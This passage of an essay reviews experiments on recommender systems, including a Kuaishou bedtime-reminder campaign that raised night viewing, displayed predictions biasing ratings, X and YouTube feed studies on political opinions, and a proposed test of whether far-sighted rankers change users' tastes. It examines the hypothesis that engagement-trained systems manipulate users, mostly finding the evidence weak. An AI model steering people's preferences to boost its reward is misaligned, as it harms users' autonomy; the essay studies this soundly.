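In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to stop watching at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an experiment in which the platform promoted these clips for a week to a random 10 per cent of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a constant to the score of every reminder clip until one had appeared in the user's feed. The other 90 per cent of users got the ordinary ranking.

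Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the promoted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Only 18 per cent of the promoted group received a clip, against 2 per cent of the control group, so these averages greatly understate the effect of receiving one. Luo and colleagues estimate that receiving a clip because of the promotion raised night-time use by 93 per cent. After the campaign, overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks.

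A single clip among the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed seems too little to cause this effect. Luo and colleagues think the clips gave the recommender new data, because it had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users and so had little record of whether they would watch them. The campaign put celebrities in those users' feeds, the users watched, and later updates of the system took their responses into account.

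Luo and colleagues could not inspect the system's model, so they inferred this learning from changes in the feeds. Kinds of video that celebrity fans had already been seeing tended to take up a larger share of recommendations. Games, for example, rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent and stayed there after the campaign, while the share for books fell. Viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, did not change. Celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as one would expect if the system's predictions for these users were still uncertain, but this evidence is weaker because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

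The experiment shows that a small change in ranking can alter behaviour for weeks, but not that anyone's tastes changed. Luo and colleagues themselves say the users had liked this kind of content all along and the recommender detected it. Another possibility is that some people got used to staying up late. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of rearranging the feed across 38 categories. But both could have happened, and if people watch more games after midnight, extra viewing at night would alone increase the share of games. Nobody surveyed the users, so their preferences remain unknown.

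In almost every category, the promoted group also became more likely to watch what the system recommended. This would happen if the system had made these users easier to satisfy, as Russell claims such systems do, but it would also happen if the system had only learned more about them.

Night-time viewing rose after the platform asked users to reduce it. This result was clearly unintended, but it needn't involve an unintended goal, because a myopic model that learns which videos people watch would also have learned from the reminder clips and recommended more videos like them. Although the result worked against the campaign, it served engagement, the measure on which the platform's revenue depends.

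### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some recommenders ask people directly what they liked. A film service might predict that a user will give a film four stars, display the prediction, and ask for his own rating after he has watched it. Engineers treat his rating as the truth and check the prediction against it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reviews experiments showing that the displayed prediction influences the rating. Users gave higher ratings after consuming an item when researchers had artificially raised the prediction, and lower ratings when researchers had lowered it.

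This effect can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would have given the film three stars, but he sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.3. The system's error is now 0.7 stars instead of 1, although its model of him has not improved. The system's output has made his ratings more predictable, which is close to what Russell describes. When engineers retrain the model on the 3.3 rating, the training data includes part of the model's error.

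It is less clear that the user's preferences have changed. He may have enjoyed the film as much as he would have otherwise but given it a rating closer to the prediction he was shown. Adomavicius and colleagues define the effect in terms of *stated* preferences, and they call it pollution because it contaminates the data. The experiments also don't test whether a system would seek the effect, since the researchers chose the false predictions themselves.

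### Political opinions after a different feed

Three recent experiments changed what people saw online and then surveyed them about politics. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube that offered real YouTube videos and recommendations on gun control and the minimum wage. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed the newest posts from the accounts they followed.

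| Experiment | People | Length | Changed feed | Comparison feed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883, including a further test of extreme videos | One session | Three of four suggested videos on the same side as the last one | Two videos from each side | None detectable |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | Hostile political posts moved down | Unmodified | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
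| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | Hostile political posts added | Unmodified | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic | Chronological | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Chronological | Algorithmic | None detectable |

In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, people chose up to five videos and watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their opinions. The surveys did detect an effect from the first video, which the researchers assigned, on people with moderate opinions. In the additional test, some people watched videos that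 grew steadily more extreme and others watched videos that did not. This also made little difference to their attitudes.

Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what these people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostility instead of slant. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or dislike of the other party's supporters, and counted the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the intervention. For one group, the extension then moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with the control group. For the other, it added hostile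 posts from fellow participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts of 2.1 and 2.5 degrees to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, almost reach zero. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as one would expect of a real effect, and responses to short surveys inside the feed shifted by 3.2 and 2.6 degrees. Anger also shifted by about 5 points out of 100 while people were reading, though no emotional effect was detectable the day after the study ended.

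The study later appeared in *Science*, and Northeastern University reports an average shift of about two degrees in each direction in the published version. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from these numbers, because the experiment took place during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The experiment is still good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about others within a week.

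The experiment provides less support for the idea that a platform would gain from making people hostile. Neither intervention significantly changed how often participants visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and shared. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. However, the experiment could have missed effects that matter to a company, since platforms launch changes for gains of a fraction of 1 per cent. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, and assuming that the standard deviation of engagement across users equals its mean, an experiment with about 265 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 25 per cent or more.

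### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's unmodified algorithm in the summer of 2023. Users of the chronological feed who were assigned to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents appear to account for the shift, as Democrats' views hardly changed. The switch had no measurable effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

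For people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues had found the same on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the chronological feed in that study changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but did not detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes.

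Gauthier and colleagues offer an alternative to the common reading of the earlier result as evidence that feed algorithms have no political effect. Participants who switched to X's algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years had already chosen whom to follow under its influence, so many of those accounts stayed in their feeds after it was turned off.

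This explanation fits the data on followed accounts, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge an alternative. The 24 per cent of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond, such as wanting more control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

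The result supports premise 3 for a deployed recommender if "state" includes political opinions. It also suggests how a single recommendation could have a lasting influence, since a user who follows an account because of it may see that account's posts for years.

### What a few weeks can miss

If a feed shifted people's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations over a year at a steady rate, the shift after seven weeks would be 0.016 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 61,000 people in each group. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 in each group when they switched the algorithm on. Their confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 suggests that they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.12, so they found one only because it developed within weeks. A 23-minute experiment is even less likely to detect a slow change. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic recommendations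 have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, that there are practical limits to how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people, as in A/B tests. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or from long exposure.

An experiment can also miss a change that its control group has already undergone. Most people in these control groups had used social media for years, so the experiments measured how a somewhat different feed changed the effects of the feeds they had already seen. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a study of people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 did find a drop in political polarisation.

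Null results over weeks make fast, widespread radicalisation by recommendations unlikely. They do not rule out slower change, but they are not evidence for it either. A feed's influence may not build up steadily, because people may get bored, hear the other side from friends, or reach a point where more of the same has no further effect.

The experiments also mostly measured political opinions, which families, parties and the news influence too. Tastes in entertainment may be easier to change. No experiment described here measured whether anyone became obsessed with football, or whether people became more predictable after their opinions changed. Russell's own version of the claim is therefore still largely untested on real users.

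### Why an effect is not evidence of an aim

In most of these studies, researchers designed the change, so the results cannot show what a recommender would have done on its own. Liu and colleagues changed YouTube's suggestions, and Piccardi and colleagues wrote the rule that moved hostile posts. Only Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people's opinions after exposure to an algorithm that a company had designed for its own purposes.

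Even there, the shift in opinion could be a side effect. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that promotes popular posts will promote conservative activists if their posts are popular, whether or not those posts persuade anyone. People at the company might also have wanted conservative content to do well, and Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the owner's preferences. (An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company.)

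If the algorithm shifted opinions because doing so raised engagement, users must engage more when they become more conservative, and the algorithm's choices must depend on that. The algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but a feed of popular posts would probably do so even if no one's opinions changed. The experiment had no group that received the algorithm's posts without being influenced by them, so its results don't establish whether the shift in opinions contributed to the increase.

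Audits examine what a recommender shows without measuring its effect on people. If YouTube's recommender had learned that extreme users watch more, one might expect accounts that follow its suggestions to see increasingly extreme videos. Researchers test this with bots, automated accounts that watch videos according to fixed rules.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people, some of whom had watched extremist videos. According to Liu and colleagues, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extremist history once the bots switched to moderate content. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports that Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, concluded that users who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they do now. This suggests that viewers' own choices account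 for much of the extreme content they watch.

Other audits partly disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024) describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels, which found that YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. It also describes a study that found a filter bubble, where recommendations narrow to what a user already watches. The effect was strongest for right-leaning users. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Haroon and colleagues in which videos grew slightly more extreme as bots followed more recommendations. YouTube updated its algorithm in 2019, so later audits cannot establish what earlier versions did.

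A bot also has no tastes for a recommender to change. A real system that first tested how each user responded, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated one did, might never recommend polarising content to a bot whose clicks did not resemble a susceptible person's. Audits that use bots can find a recommender that pushes everyone towards extreme content, but they could miss one that pushes only susceptible people.

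### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A company could test whether a recommender changes users because its training rewards doing so. It would train two rankers with the same inputs, network and candidate videos. One would be trained to maximize only immediate engagement, while the other would also count engagement over the following months. The company would randomly assign each user to one ranker for a year.

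The far-sighted ranker would need a longer horizon than Kuaishou's policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 per session instead of 0.95, engagement 60 sessions ahead would count for 55 per cent as much as engagement now, which would reward the ranker for creating a taste that takes a month to develop. Each ranker would also have to learn only from its own users. Luo and colleagues warn that when one system learns from both groups, what it learns from treated users also affects the control group, making the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

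Myopic systems also influence people, so only the difference between the groups would measure the effect of foresight. A third group with a chronological feed would help identify changes unrelated to personalised ranking, such as a new interest in football during a World Cup.

Researchers would have to measure users' preferences outside the platform, because behaviour on it is an unreliable measure of them. Displayed predictions can alter people's ratings, and a click may reflect what the system has learned about a user rather than a change in the user. People also click strategically. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people would see.

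One method would be to pay a sample from each group to choose videos from a separate catalogue at the start of the year and every few months afterwards. Everyone would see the same catalogue, with a short preview of each video, so that people who had only learned where to find chess videos would have no advantage. Surveys could ask about people's opinions and whether they were glad of any change. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,400 people in each group, a small number for a large platform. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who stopped using the app, to avoid mistaking departures for changes in taste.

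A difference in tastes would not show that the new tastes increased engagement. To test that, the company could move a random half of the far-sighted ranker's users to the myopic ranker at the end of the year and compare their engagement with that of people who had used the myopic ranker throughout. Both groups would then have the same ranker, so any remaining difference would have to come from the users themselves or from what the system had recorded about them.

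| Tastes after a year | Engagement after the switch to the myopic ranker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | No higher than in the myopic group | The far-sighted ranker served existing tastes better |
| Same in both groups | Still higher | A habit of using the app, or better records of what people like |
| Changed more by the far-sighted ranker | No higher than in the myopic group | The change in tastes brought no lasting gain |
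| Changed more by the far-sighted ranker | Still higher | The changed tastes may be increasing engagement |

The last result would support premises 2, 3 and 4: some states yield more engagement, recommendations can move people into them, and a learning algorithm can learn this. It would not quite establish premise 5, that training selected the policy because of its effect on users. Users might have formed a habit while their tastes changed, and the habit alone could explain the gain.

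The company could test this by training another far-sighted ranker with a reward that left out any gain from changed tastes, as in Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective. If this ranker stopped changing people's tastes, the original had probably been changing them to increase engagement. If it changed them just as much, the change was a by-product. The test would need a model of how each person would have behaved with their old tastes, and the surveys from the start of the year would provide data for it.

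Such an experiment would expose people to a system that researchers suspect changes them, so it should include only people who consent. Volunteers may be unusually wary of being influenced, which could make the effect look smaller. However, platforms already use far-sighted rankers on people who have not agreed to any experiment, and they do not publish measurements of those people's tastes.

None of the published studies described here carried out the whole design, but several carried out parts of it. Ie and colleagues' three-week test at YouTube compared a far-sighted ranking with a more short-sighted one, but reported only engagement. Cai and colleagues' longer test at Kuaishou had no short-sighted comparison group and did not survey users' tastes. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed opinions but could not control how X trained its algorithm. A company may have run the full experiment privately.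 One that hasn't could start by adding a survey to its next long test of a far-sighted ranker.
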